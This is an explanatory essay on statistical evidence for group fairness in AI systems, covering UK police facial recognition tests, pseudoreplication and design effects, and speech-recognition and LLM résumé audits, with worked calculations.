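The seven alerts came from only three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published rates show how many each person triggered. NPL calculated a false positive rate for each person and averaged these within each group. The average for the 60 Black women was 0.83%, so their individual rates add up to 60 × 0.83%, or about 50%. Only one of the 60 triggered any false alerts, so she must have triggered them on about five of her ten walks. The same calculation gives one alert for each of the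 two men. The standard errors fit this too, because in all three groups they equal the rate, which is what the formula gives when one person accounts for the whole rate.

NPL was right to treat each person, rather than each walk, as one observation. If walks were counted as independent observations, the excess among Black women would look highly significant (p = 0.001), even though it comes from one woman. But only three people triggered false alerts, which is very little evidence about groups. Of the 401 participants, 111 were Black, so the difference between Black participants and everyone else can be significant only if all three people are Black. Even if Black people were five times as likely as everyone else to trigger false alerts, all three would be Black little more than a quarter of the time.

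The laboratory's researchers write that there were too few alerts at threshold 55 to reveal any variation between groups. They sensibly define equitable performance as outcomes that are "broadly equivalent" for different groups, but the rule they apply is weaker. Under it, a difference counts against the software only if it is statistically significant and also matters to the people affected, for example because one group's false positive rate exceeds 1 in 1,000. Any gap that is not significant passes, so a smaller test makes the software more likely to pass. With 40 participants instead of 401, there would have been about a three-in-four chance of no false alerts at that threshold, and the software would have passed on even less evidence.

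### What lower thresholds reveal

NPL also examined lower thresholds, at which the software makes more mistakes. In the table, the alerts for Black participants and the total at threshold 40 are calculated from the published rates and group sizes, assuming ten walks per participant.

| Threshold | False alerts | From Black participants | Rate for Black women | Rate for white women | Significant difference between groups? |
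|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 117 | about 77 | 10.24% | 0.24% | Yes |
| 45 | 48 | 39 | 5.02% | 0% | Yes |
| 50 | 21 | 19 | 2.67% | 0% | Yes |
| 55 | 7 | 6 | 0.83% | 0% | No |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 0.33% | 0% | No |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | No errors to compare |

Black participants made up 28% of the sample and accounted for most of the false alerts at every threshold that produced any. At threshold 40, the gap between Black and white women is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5.5 to 14.5. The pattern hardly changes between thresholds 50 and 55, but the result stops being significant because the number of people with false alerts falls from ten to three.

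This does not prove that the gap persists at 55. The highest-scoring false matches might mostly involve chance lookalikes or poor photographs, and these might be spread more evenly across groups than lower-scoring ones, but this is a guess that the few alerts at 55 and 60 do not support. NPL chose a watchlist far larger than any police force has used because differences between groups can be easier to see outside normal operating conditions. It makes sense to give the results obtained this way some weight when judging the system under normal conditions.

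NPL (2025) tested software made by the German company Cognitec, which British police use to compare a suspect's picture with the custody photographs in a national database. At a low threshold, the software made many errors, with a false positive rate of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. These gaps were too large to attribute to chance, and the Home Office acknowledged the bias. Police forces had nevertheless lobbied successfully to use the biased system because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm used for such searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn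 Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence and needed checking before they acted on it.

NeoFace, the software London's Metropolitan Police uses, led to a dispute similar to the one over Corsight. NPL (2023) found no significant difference between groups in false positives at a threshold of 0.6, and the Met cited the test as evidence that its system was not biased. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who had reviewed the Met's early trials, disagreed. The test had produced only seven false matches at 0.6, too few to establish that the software treats groups equally.

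Essex Police then applied the result to a different product. In an earlier assessment, the force promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to equalise false positive rates. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the NeoFace test, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Each program has its own scoring scale, so a threshold that is safe for one can't be assumed safe for another.

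### When a test finds no errors

At threshold 63 NPL observed no false alerts and recorded "no variation" between groups. The usual standard error is no help when there are no errors, but the rule of three still gives an upper bound for the true rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent people produce no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

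e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = 3.00 and p = 3/n

The bound is 3/401, or 0.75%, for all 401 participants and 3/60, or 5%, for the 60 Black women. A test in which none of the 60 women triggers a false alert therefore cannot rule out that one Black woman in twenty is prone to them, at least against a watchlist of 180,000.

NPL saw no false alert with a score above 61. In August 2025 one of Essex Police's cameras wrongly matched a passer-by to a photograph of a missing child with a score of 75.46. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, records that the photograph showed the child from the side and that the passer-by and the child looked very similar.

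The rule also applies to deployments. Essex Police resumed live face recognition in April 2026, and Biometric Update reports no false matches in the first 353,000 faces. If those faces were independent, the true rate would be at most about 1 in 118,000. For a group that made up a twentieth of the passers-by, however, the upper limit would be about 1 in 5,900. Many people walk past the same van more than once, so the faces are not fully independent and the real limits are higher.

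The count of zero also depends on someone noticing mistakes. The cameras produced 173 alerts, but officers approached people in only 143 cases. One entry on Essex Police's list of deployments shows no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention.

### Two studies of the Essex system

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the Essex system on the street in February 2025, when 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford. The resulting report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, is dated 12 March 2026. At threshold 55, the system identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89% in NPL's test. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than other participants. According to Jennings, it identified about 10 more people per 100 Black participants than per 100 white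 participants.

One study found a significant difference in recognition and the other did not, but they do not necessarily conflict, because two studies can observe similar gaps and fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold. The two results look fairly close when we compare how often the software missed people. In NPL's test, it missed Black participants on 9.2% of walks and everyone else on about 11.3%. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that in the Cambridge study the system was 27% more likely to identify Black people than others. With an overall identification rate of 50.7%, this implies that it missed about 40% of Black participants and 52% of the rest. The software therefore missed Black participants about a fifth less often than others in NPL's test and about a quarter less often in the Cambridge study.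 The gap was about 2 percentage points in NPL's test and about 13 in the Cambridge study, partly because the system missed many more people overall in the Cambridge study.

The test conditions probably explain much of the difference in overall recognition. NPL's watchlist photographs met the police standard for custody pictures and were taken on the same day as the walks. The weather was sunny, and staff had told participants not to look down at their phones. A police watchlist is likely to include older and worse photographs, and some of the people on it are likely to be looking at their phones when they pass the camera.

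NPL's researchers also note that recognition varied significantly from day to day, from 84% on Oxford Street on 7 July to 93% at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, and that more of the Black participants attended on 28 July than on any other date. This would make the software look better at recognising Black people than it is. If half of the Black participants came that day, differences between days would explain more than half of the 2-point gap. This effect can't explain why NPL found a smaller gap than the Cambridge researchers did, because removing it would shrink NPL's gap further.

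The Cambridge result may also be less certain than it looks. The study's 2,251 observations came from repeated walks by 188 participants, only about 45 of whom were Black. If all the observations were independent, a 13-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.4 points and be highly significant. If the software always recognised some people and never recognised others, the standard error would be about 8.4 points and the gap would not be significant. The true standard error is somewhere between the two, so an analysis that ignored the repeated walks would overstate the evidence.

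Technical causes are also possible. Wilding and Booth mention in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Corsight may have overtrained the software on Black faces, and that changing its settings might help.

The two studies agree more on false alerts than the public discussion suggests. Six people set off false alerts in the Cambridge study and four of them were Black, although Black participants provided only 23.8% of the observations. Bland and Verrey wrote that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. That seems about right, since four or more of the six would be Black by chance about 3% of the time. The exact 95% interval for the Black share of false alerts runs from 22% to 96%, which just includes 23.8%. If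 one of the four had been white, the equivalent probability, for three or more, would have been 15%.

The three people who had false alerts at threshold 55 in NPL's study fit the same pattern. Across the two studies, six of the nine people with false alerts were Black, in samples that were about a quarter Black. If race made no difference, at least six of the nine would be Black only about 1% of the time. This calculation is rough because the studies differed in their conditions and watchlists, but it shows why a second inconclusive result shouldn't cancel out the first.

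### How Essex Police responded

Essex Police paused its deployments on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. In *Live Facial Recognition*, the force also attributes the pause to the Cambridge findings. The force asked Corsight to revise the software, and Corsight reported that it had reduced the disparity in recognition. The changes may well have helped, but neither study describes the revised version.

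The force also consulted Paul Taylor, the police service's chief scientific adviser. Bland and Verrey had suggested a threshold below 55. Taylor advised against going below 50 except in unusual circumstances. He also advised against going above 55, because the police would miss more offenders. A threshold of 51 would have identified 1.7% more people, but he did not think this was necessarily worth a rise of 0.23% in false alarms. Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 and introduced quarterly reviews of who is stopped.

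Essex Police have claimed more in public than the research found. The force wrote that neither study found evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people, and Jennings's summary of the Cambridge results says "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification." But Bland and Verrey had reported an imbalance and advised caution about it. A spokesperson quoted by Computer Weekly said the second study showed no statistically relevant bias, which is true of the significance tests at a threshold of 55 but leaves out the results at lower thresholds.

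The force's own records cannot settle the question. Its review of past deployments found no disparity in alerts, stops or arrests. But according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the force told the committee that it could not determine whom the system had missed, because it deletes the faces that do not match. The total number of faces scanned is also unclear. The force's website gives four false alerts in "more than 108,000 faces", or about one in 27,000, while Jennings gives four in 2,586,230, or about one in 650,000. The larger total is more plausible, since an earlier assessment had already counted 383,000.

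The website also attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality watchlist pictures. But Jennings describes one of the pictures as reasonable and says another, the side view of the missing child, was well above the recommended file size.

The ethics committee gave the most sensible advice. According to ecda, it told Essex Police not to ignore either study and suggested that the two research teams work out together why their results differed.

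### Eight out of ten

In 2025 the Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from a year of live face recognition, eight of which involved Black people. The force described the imbalance as not statistically significant.

The exact 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 10 runs from about 44% to 97%. If the ten alerts were independent, the imbalance is significant if Black people made up less than about 44% of the faces scanned, and not otherwise. A small sample does not by itself make a result insignificant. To test for significance, the Met needed to know or assume what share of the people who walked past its cameras were Black.

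| Assumed Black share of faces scanned | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 if everyone had the same risk | Black people's risk relative to others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% (their share of London's population in 2021) | 1 in 260,000 | 26 times | 5 to 250 |
| 25% | 1 in 2,400 | 12 times | 2.4 to 116 |
| 40% | 1 in 81 | 6 times | 1.2 to 58 |
| 50% | 1 in 18 | 4 times | 0.8 to 39 |

London's population is the wrong comparison because police choose where to park their vans. Black people make up around a quarter of the population in the boroughs where their share is highest. A crowd that is more than 44% Black is possible at a particular place and time, but it would be surprising across a year of deployments. The Met could check by having observers or software estimate the make-up of a sample of the crowd, although this would raise privacy questions.

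Even a highly significant result would not show that the software is worse at telling Black faces apart, because the make-up of a watchlist can also affect differences in false positive rates, as NPL notes. Software is more likely to confuse two people of the same sex and ethnicity, so if many of the people on the watchlist are Black, Black passers-by have more chances of a false match. Essex Police does not normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists.

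### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test requires evidence that two groups receive the same treatment. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest gap they would accept as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to show that the gap is smaller than the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the groups are equivalent within that margin. In practice, they check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap falls inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

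NPL's recognition rates at threshold 55 show how this differs from the usual test. NPL did not set a margin, so the 5-point margin used here is only an illustration.

| Comparison | Gap in recognition | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1.9 points | −1.1 to 4.9 | Yes, just |
| Black and white participants | 3.2 points | −0.3 to 6.7 | Not shown |
| Black men and white men | 7.8 points | 4 to 12 | Not shown |

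NPL found no significant variation by sex, ethnicity or the two combined. The equivalence test gives fair evidence that the software recognises men and women about equally often, but for Black and white participants the data are consistent with both no gap and a gap of more than 6 points. Black men and white men had the highest and lowest rates of the six groups, so the interval for that pair is less certain than it looks, and NPL's joint test of all six groups gave a p-value of 0.15. Even so, these figures do not support a claim that the software recognises the two groups equally well.

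Equivalence tests need large samples. If the software truly recognises 90% of people in both groups, a study needs about 620 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 3,900 per group to have the same chance of showing it within 2 points. Software tested on too few people will usually fail an equivalence test but pass under NPL's rule.

Someone has to decide how much worse a system may treat one group before the difference matters, because statistics alone can't determine that margin. The people affected should have a say in the decision. The margin has to be set before the results are known, because afterwards it is easy to choose one just wide enough for the system to pass. A margin for false alerts also has to specify whether it limits the difference between two rates or their ratio, because one rate can be ten times the other even when both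 are tiny.

### Fewer false alerts or equal false alerts?

Defenders of high thresholds can reasonably reply that raising the threshold protects everyone, including the group most at risk. In NPL's test, raising it from 45 to 55 reduced the number of people with false alerts from 27 to 3 and the false-alert rate for Black women from 5.02% to 0.83%, while recognition fell only from 94% to 89%. If the aim is to avoid wrongly stopping Black women, this is an improvement whether or not white women also benefit.

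Small watchlists should also reduce false alerts. NPL assumes that false alerts fall in proportion to watchlist length, so a list of 1,800 should produce a hundredth as many as one of 180,000. Essex Police's lists average about 2,000. National police guidance suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000, and there is fairly strong evidence that the software meets this at threshold 55. One of the 60 Black women triggered false alerts, and the exact 95% interval for that proportion reaches about 9%. Even if 9% of Black women set off a false alert every time they passed, a watchlist of 1,800 would lower the group's rate to about 1 in 1,100.

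This supports a claim about how many people are harmed, but not a claim of equal treatment, which requires evidence about how the remaining false alerts are distributed. Raising the threshold shrinks the difference between groups' false alert rates almost automatically, because all the rates approach zero, but the ratio between them may stay the same or grow.

Jennings's assessment cites a 2022 American test of an earlier Corsight program, in which the false match rates were 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women. The assessment presents the difference, 0.0006, as evidence of very even performance, but dividing the rates shows that Black women were more than twice as likely to be falsely matched. That ratio is still far smaller than the one NPL found at threshold 40, where the rate for white women is based on only about two false alerts. The tests also involved different tasks,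 so neither ratio can be assumed to hold on the street.

A higher threshold can also widen the gap in recognition. At threshold 40, the software recognised 98.6% of Black men and 94.1% of white men, a gap of 4.5 points. At 55, the gap was 7.8 points. As Bland told Wilding and Booth, an offender who walks past the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. Two academics argue in Policing Insight that current systems are not less accurate for non-white faces. NPL's recognition rates for Black and Asian participants fit that view, but its false alert rates do not.

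The number of people harmed also depends on how many faces the police scan. In January 2026 the home secretary announced a fivefold increase in the number of vans, to 50. If they scan five times as many faces, a threshold that halves the false alert rate will still result in two and a half times as many false alerts as before.

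## When do a thousand trials count as only a few people?

Suppose testers ask 20 people to give a household robot 50 spoken commands each. The resulting 1,000 recordings contain far less information than one command from each of 1,000 people would. If the robot struggles with someone's accent, it will probably fail on many of that person's 50 commands, while it will understand nearly all 50 from a speaker it finds easy. After the first few commands from each person, the testers mostly learn more about that speaker and little about how the robot would cope with somebody new.

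Treating such repeats as independent evidence is called pseudoreplication. Biologists face the same problem. *Improving rigor and reproducibility in western blot experiments with the blotRig analysis*, a guide to a method for measuring proteins, warns against analysing several tissue samples from one animal as if they came from several animals.

### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which repeated trials inflate the variance of an average, compared with the same number of independent trials. When each person contributes m trials, it is

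design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where r, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's trials are. It is the share of all the variation between trials that comes from stable differences between people. If r is 0, two trials from one person are no more alike than trials from two strangers. If r is 1, everyone either always succeeds or always fails.

The formula follows from splitting the variance in two. If single trials have variance σ² and there are k people, the variance of the overall success rate is

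(σ²/k) × [r + (1 − r)/m]

More trials per person shrink only the second term in the bracket. Dividing the whole expression by σ²/(km), the variance for km independent trials, gives the design effect.

For the robot, m is 50. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 recordings are equivalent to 1,000/10.8, or about 93 independent ones. Even a million commands from the same 20 people would be equivalent to no more than 20/0.2 = 100. Forty people giving five commands each would produce 200 recordings, equivalent to about 111 independent ones.

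| r | Design effect with 50 trials per person | What 1,000 trials from 20 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 671 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 290 |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 |

An r of 0.2 is not extreme. If the robot understands 90% of commands overall, this r means speakers' success rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

Suppose ten of the speakers are native and ten non-native, and the robot does 5 points better with the native speakers. An analysis that treats the 500 recordings per group as independent gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a p-value of 0.008. The correct standard error is √10.8 times as large, or 6.2 points, which raises the p-value to 0.42. If there were no true gap, the first analysis would still give a significant result about 55% of the time.

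In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (automatic speech recognition), Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) simulated the same mistake using two groups with identical true error rates. Each group had 100 speakers, with 50 utterances per speaker. When speakers differed considerably, an analysis that ignored who was speaking found a significant gap in 42.6% of simulations, when it should have found one in only 5%. That simulation's settings imply an r of only about 0.09. With the same number of utterances spread over 500 speakers per group, the rate fell to 14.9%.

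Whether the repeats count in full depends on the claim. If the robot will only ever serve the 20 residents of one care home, those residents are the population, and all 1,000 recordings help measure how well it serves them. The small number of people becomes a problem when testers generalise from these residents to native and non-native speakers at large. Repeats also help when comparing two microphones or two lighting conditions on the same people, because stable differences between people then largely cancel out. These differences do not cancel in a comparison between groups, so it mattered that one woman caused most of the false alerts in the police camera test.

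### A few names can't stand for a group

The same argument applies to whatever a researcher uses to represent a group, such as names, photographs or recorded voices. The psychologist Herbert Clark made it in 1973 about the words in language experiments, and Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended it in 2012 to social psychology, where studies often use pictures of people. If an experiment shows every participant the same few faces, adding participants will make the result more precise for those faces, but other faces might give a different result. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a statistics tutorial, recommends treating both participants and stimuli as random samples, so that the conclusion can extend to new people and new stimuli.

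Suppose an auditor tests a hiring model with four women's names and four men's names on thousands of identical résumés. The model selects women and men at the same rate on average, but within each sex the names' success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. The choice of names alone then gives the measured gap between the sexes a standard error of 2 × √(2/4), or 1.4 points. Adding résumés doesn't reduce this error, but using 40 names per sex would reduce it to 0.4 points.

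The auditor can limit the claim to how the model treated those eight names, but few readers are interested in those names alone. A robot simulation that runs thousands of trials on a fixed set of faces has the same limitation.

### Speech recognition audits

Some of the best-known evidence of racial gaps in AI comes from speech recognition, but some gaps reported in this field fade when researchers count people instead of trials. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of words the system replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

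Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into snippets and matched 2,141 from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and the gap was large for all five systems.

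The reported standard errors, 0.4 and 0.3 points, are evidently based on the number of snippets, because they are too small to be based on the number of speakers. For 73 people, a standard error of 0.4 would mean that speakers' error rates had a standard deviation of only about 3 points, but the median error rate ranged from 20% to 38% across the three places where the Black speakers lived. Correcting the standard errors hardly matters here. Even in the worst case, where r is 1 and each speaker counts once, the standard error of the gap would be about 3 points, assuming equal numbers of snippets per speaker. The 95% interval for the 16-point gap would then run from about 10 to 22.

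The speakers also came from only five places. The Black speakers lived in Princeville, Washington and Rochester, and the white speakers in Sacramento and Humboldt County. If places were the unit of analysis, there would be five observations. All three places with Black speakers had higher median error rates than both places with white speakers, but chance alone would produce that order one time in ten. In Rochester, where Koenecke and colleagues interviewed 13 people, the median was 20%, close to Sacramento's 18%. They cautioned that they had too few speakers in each place to know whether such local patterns were general.

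Gender gaps have been less stable. Liu and colleagues tested a speech recogniser on two standard sets of recordings from LibriSpeech, which consists of people reading books aloud. The recogniser made significantly fewer errors for men than for women on one set, and significantly more on the other. In *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen2-Audio, a newer model that can answer questions about audio as well as transcribe it. The table shows men's error rate divided by women's, with 95% intervals.

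| Recordings | System | Ignoring who is speaking | Allowing for differences between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Clean, 40 speakers | 2021 recogniser | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) |
| Test-Other, 33 speakers | 2021 recogniser | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |
| Test-Clean, 40 speakers | Qwen2-Audio | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.94) | 0.78 (0.60 to 1.01) |
| Test-Other, 33 speakers | Qwen2-Audio | 1.16 (1.01 to 1.33) | 1.13 (0.88 to 1.45) |

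Both systems show a gap in the same direction on each set of recordings, but that direction differs between the two sets. The results would follow this pattern if they depended mainly on who made the recordings or what they read. All four gaps stop being statistically significant once the analysis accounts for differences between speakers. Liu concludes that differences between speakers and sentences, rather than gender itself, largely explain the gaps, but the data don't support a conclusion that strong. The third interval still includes the possibility that men have 40% fewer errors than women, so 40 speakers are too few to tell whether gender matters.

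Larger samples of speakers now exist. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) released Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,500 voice commands from 593 paid Americans. It includes 180 Black and 124 white speakers, but only 17 of Middle Eastern or North African origin, who supply 749 utterances. After adjusting for differences between individual speakers, Veliche and colleagues estimated that one of their own systems made about half as many errors per word for white speakers as for Black speakers (a ratio of 0.51, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.57). The raw error rates, 4.0% for white speakers and 4.9% for Black speakers, give a ratio of 0.82. The two ratios probably differ because a few speakers with very high error rates can raise a group's raw rate a great deal but have less effect on an estimate for the typical speaker.

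*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech models on the same recordings, including five built around large language models. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model, the rates were 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call the gap between Black and white speakers significant for eight models, but they calculated their intervals by resampling utterances, and each speaker supplied about 45 of them. If r were 0.2, the gap would be significant for only five models. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, it would remain significant even if r were 1.

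The nine models are also not nine independent tests, because they all transcribed the same 180 Black speakers. Testing a new group of people adds more evidence than running another model on the same recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* describes one such test, which used recordings from home healthcare. An Amazon transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients.

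The results for the smallest groups in the nine-model comparison are much less reliable. Ginjala and colleagues include any first language with at least 50 utterances, which in this dataset could come from two people. One of the older models had an error rate of 14.3% for native French speakers and 1.0% for native Filipino speakers, and the gap may well reflect a few individuals.

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimate how many speakers are needed to compare error rates between groups. If speakers' error rates within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group. Longer recordings make each speaker's error rate more precise but don't reduce the differences between speakers. When Herron and colleagues compared Fair-Speech speakers who differed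 in only one recorded attribute, the disadvantage of Black speakers persisted in all three models they tested, while the gaps by age and gender faded. They had first removed speakers with extreme error rates, which makes averages more stable but can exclude the people a system serves worst.

### Résumé audits of language models

Researchers test whether a language model discriminates in hiring by giving it résumés that are identical except for signs of the applicant's race or gender, usually the name. Economists have long used the same method on human employers. Two audits from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about which gender newer models favour.

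In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked models whether to call an applicant for a phone interview. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate an applicant's salary, among other tasks.

| | Callback audit | Salary audit |
|---|---|---|
| Names per group | Not stated (from the lists of two field experiments) | 670 to 1,452 full names |
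| Résumés | 24,024 matched Black and white pairs for 6,006 job postings, extended to 48,048 pairs for gender | 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions (two genders, six ethnic groups) |
| Prompts | One | Three salary instructions, each for two recruiter roles |
| Models | 14 for race, 13 for gender | 5 |
| Gender result | The 2023 model favours men by 1.9 points; 10 of 12 later models favour women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points | All five models estimate higher salaries for men, by 1.0% to 2.8% |

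The callback audit also found that GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points, while all 13 later models leaned towards Black names, nine of them significantly. Every model judged the same applicants, so different names cannot explain the reversal. But the evidence for a difference between model generations is weaker than the 24,024 pairs suggest, because GPT-3.5 is the only model in its generation. If one of the 14 models stood out for reasons unrelated to its age, there would still be a 1 in 14 chance that it was the oldest.

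The size and significance of each model's gap are less certain. Gao and colleagues allowed for several pairs sharing a job posting, but not for many pairs sharing a name. Suppose there were 20 names in each racial group. Each name would then appear in about 1,200 pairs, so even a tiny correlation between pairs with the same name would greatly increase the standard error. If stable differences between names accounted for only 4% of the variation in GPT-3.5's answers between pairs, the design effect would be about 49. The standard error would rise from 0.15 to about 1.1 points, and the 2.1-point gap would be on the edge of significance.

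For that to happen, callback rates would need to vary between names in the same group with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The later models' gaps are mostly smaller, so less variation would be enough. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which favoured Black names by 0.7 points, the standard deviation would only need to be about 1 point. Gao and colleagues could settle this by publishing the callback rate for each name.

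No full name appears on more than 12 résumés in the salary audit, which makes it look much safer from this problem, but it may have far fewer independent first names than full names. Combining 30 first names with 30 surnames gives 900 full names.

The study by Keita and colleagues has the least variety in its wording. Besides changing the name, it described men with adjectives such as "decisive" and women with adjectives such as "empathetic". Each gender had ten adjectives, four leadership phrases and three sentences about colleagues. In a separate test on 300 résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male details raised the salary in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of the four in the senior role. The masculine descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. Much of the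 gap therefore depends on a few phrases. The sample is even smaller for ethnicity, where each group has a single clause listing affiliations and, for some groups, a language, so nobody can separate the model's response to the group from its response to that clause.

Small sets of names could therefore have distorted either audit, but differences in the questions asked better explain the conflict over gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models several questions about identical résumés with men's and women's names. The models were up to three times as likely to hire the women, yet they recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar recommended for a man. Because one method produced both results, a preference for women in callbacks and for men in salaries may be a real inconsistency in how these models respond.

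The résumés, job advertisements and prompts used in an audit are also samples. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that the effects of race and gender changed with the model and the résumé. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the job advertisement and found that assertive, competitive wording lowered women's scores. That audit stated each applicant's group, which removes the problem of choosing names but makes the test less like real recruitment. An audit that uses a single résumé, advertisement or prompt supports conclusions only about that one, however many times it runs the model.

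### Analysing people instead of trials

The simplest remedy is to calculate one average per person and compare those averages. A study with ten speakers in each group then has 20 observations, and an ordinary test of them is valid whatever the value of r. However, researchers often divide the gap between groups by the standard deviation to get a standardised effect size, and *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* shows that this number depends on how many trials go into each average. If r is 0.2, a study with 50 commands per person would report an effect about 30% larger than a study with five, even if the gap in percentage points were the same.

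Averaging by person also changes the question slightly, because a pooled error rate gives more weight to people who speak more. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) tested ways of adapting speech recognition to people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to understand. On six speakers, one method was significantly better than another in the pooled results but not when every speaker counted equally. Five speakers did better with it, and the one who did worse had contributed little text.

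With so few people, researchers can use an exact test. If two methods were equally good, each speaker's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. Six speakers allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. With five speakers it is 2/32, or 0.06, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. A similar test for two separate groups shuffles the group labels. It needs at least four people in each group to reach that level, because with three in each the smallest possible p-value is 0.10.

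A cluster bootstrap keeps all the trials but resamples by person, so each person drawn contributes all of their data. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) describes a typical version that resamples speakers 1,000 times.

Resampling whole people works well with many people and poorly with few. With eight equally weighted people, the interval is typically only about three-quarters as wide as it should be, and with five, less than two-thirds. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) had eight interviewees. Resampling individual parts of the interviews gave an interval from −1.1 to 1.0 points, while resampling interviewees gave −0.1 to 1.0. The paper warns against treating the narrower interval as stronger evidence, because with eight people the limits depend heavily on who was sampled.

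Mixed-effects models, which Liu and colleagues used for the LibriSpeech comparison, estimate the differences between people directly. In its basic form, their model is

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect

The group effect is the same for everyone in a group. The speaker effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the model estimates the curve's width from the data. A wide curve means speakers differ a lot, which makes the group effect less certain. In the simulations described above, this model kept false findings at about 5%, but the smallest simulation had 100 speakers per group. With five or ten, there is little data on how much speakers differ, and the model's intervals can again be too narrow.

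These models can include an effect for each name, face or sentence as well as for each person. Some researchers instead run one analysis by person and another by item, and accept a result if both are significant. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on the same problem in brain imaging, points out that separate analyses do not keep false findings at the intended rate.

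All these methods require a record of which trials belong together. A second dataset, of 599 spoken questions, did not identify the speakers, so Liu could not account for differences between them. No analysis can make up for having only two or three people or names in a group. Recruiting more people is expensive, but a résumé audit can spread the same number of prompts over hundreds of names at almost no extra cost.

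## Can robot studies with a few dozen participants compare groups?

Adding participants takes far more resources in a robot study, which needs a working robot, a room, a supervisor and about an hour of each person's time. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) recruited 45 people to test how people respond when one robot presents itself as more than one character. It lost nine of them to robot failures and mistakes in the surveys, which left 12 for each of three versions of the robot.

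Session length limits the design too. *More than just co-workers*, an experiment on how a humanoid robot affects the performance of people working beside it, had six conditions of more than 20 minutes each. That was too much for one person, so each participant did three. The researchers planned for 14 people per comparison, partly because similar earlier studies had used that many. With groups that small, results depend a lot on who happens to be in them. Everyone worked beside the humanoid robot in one of their three conditions, and the five overlapping groups of 14 gave significantly different results in that condition.

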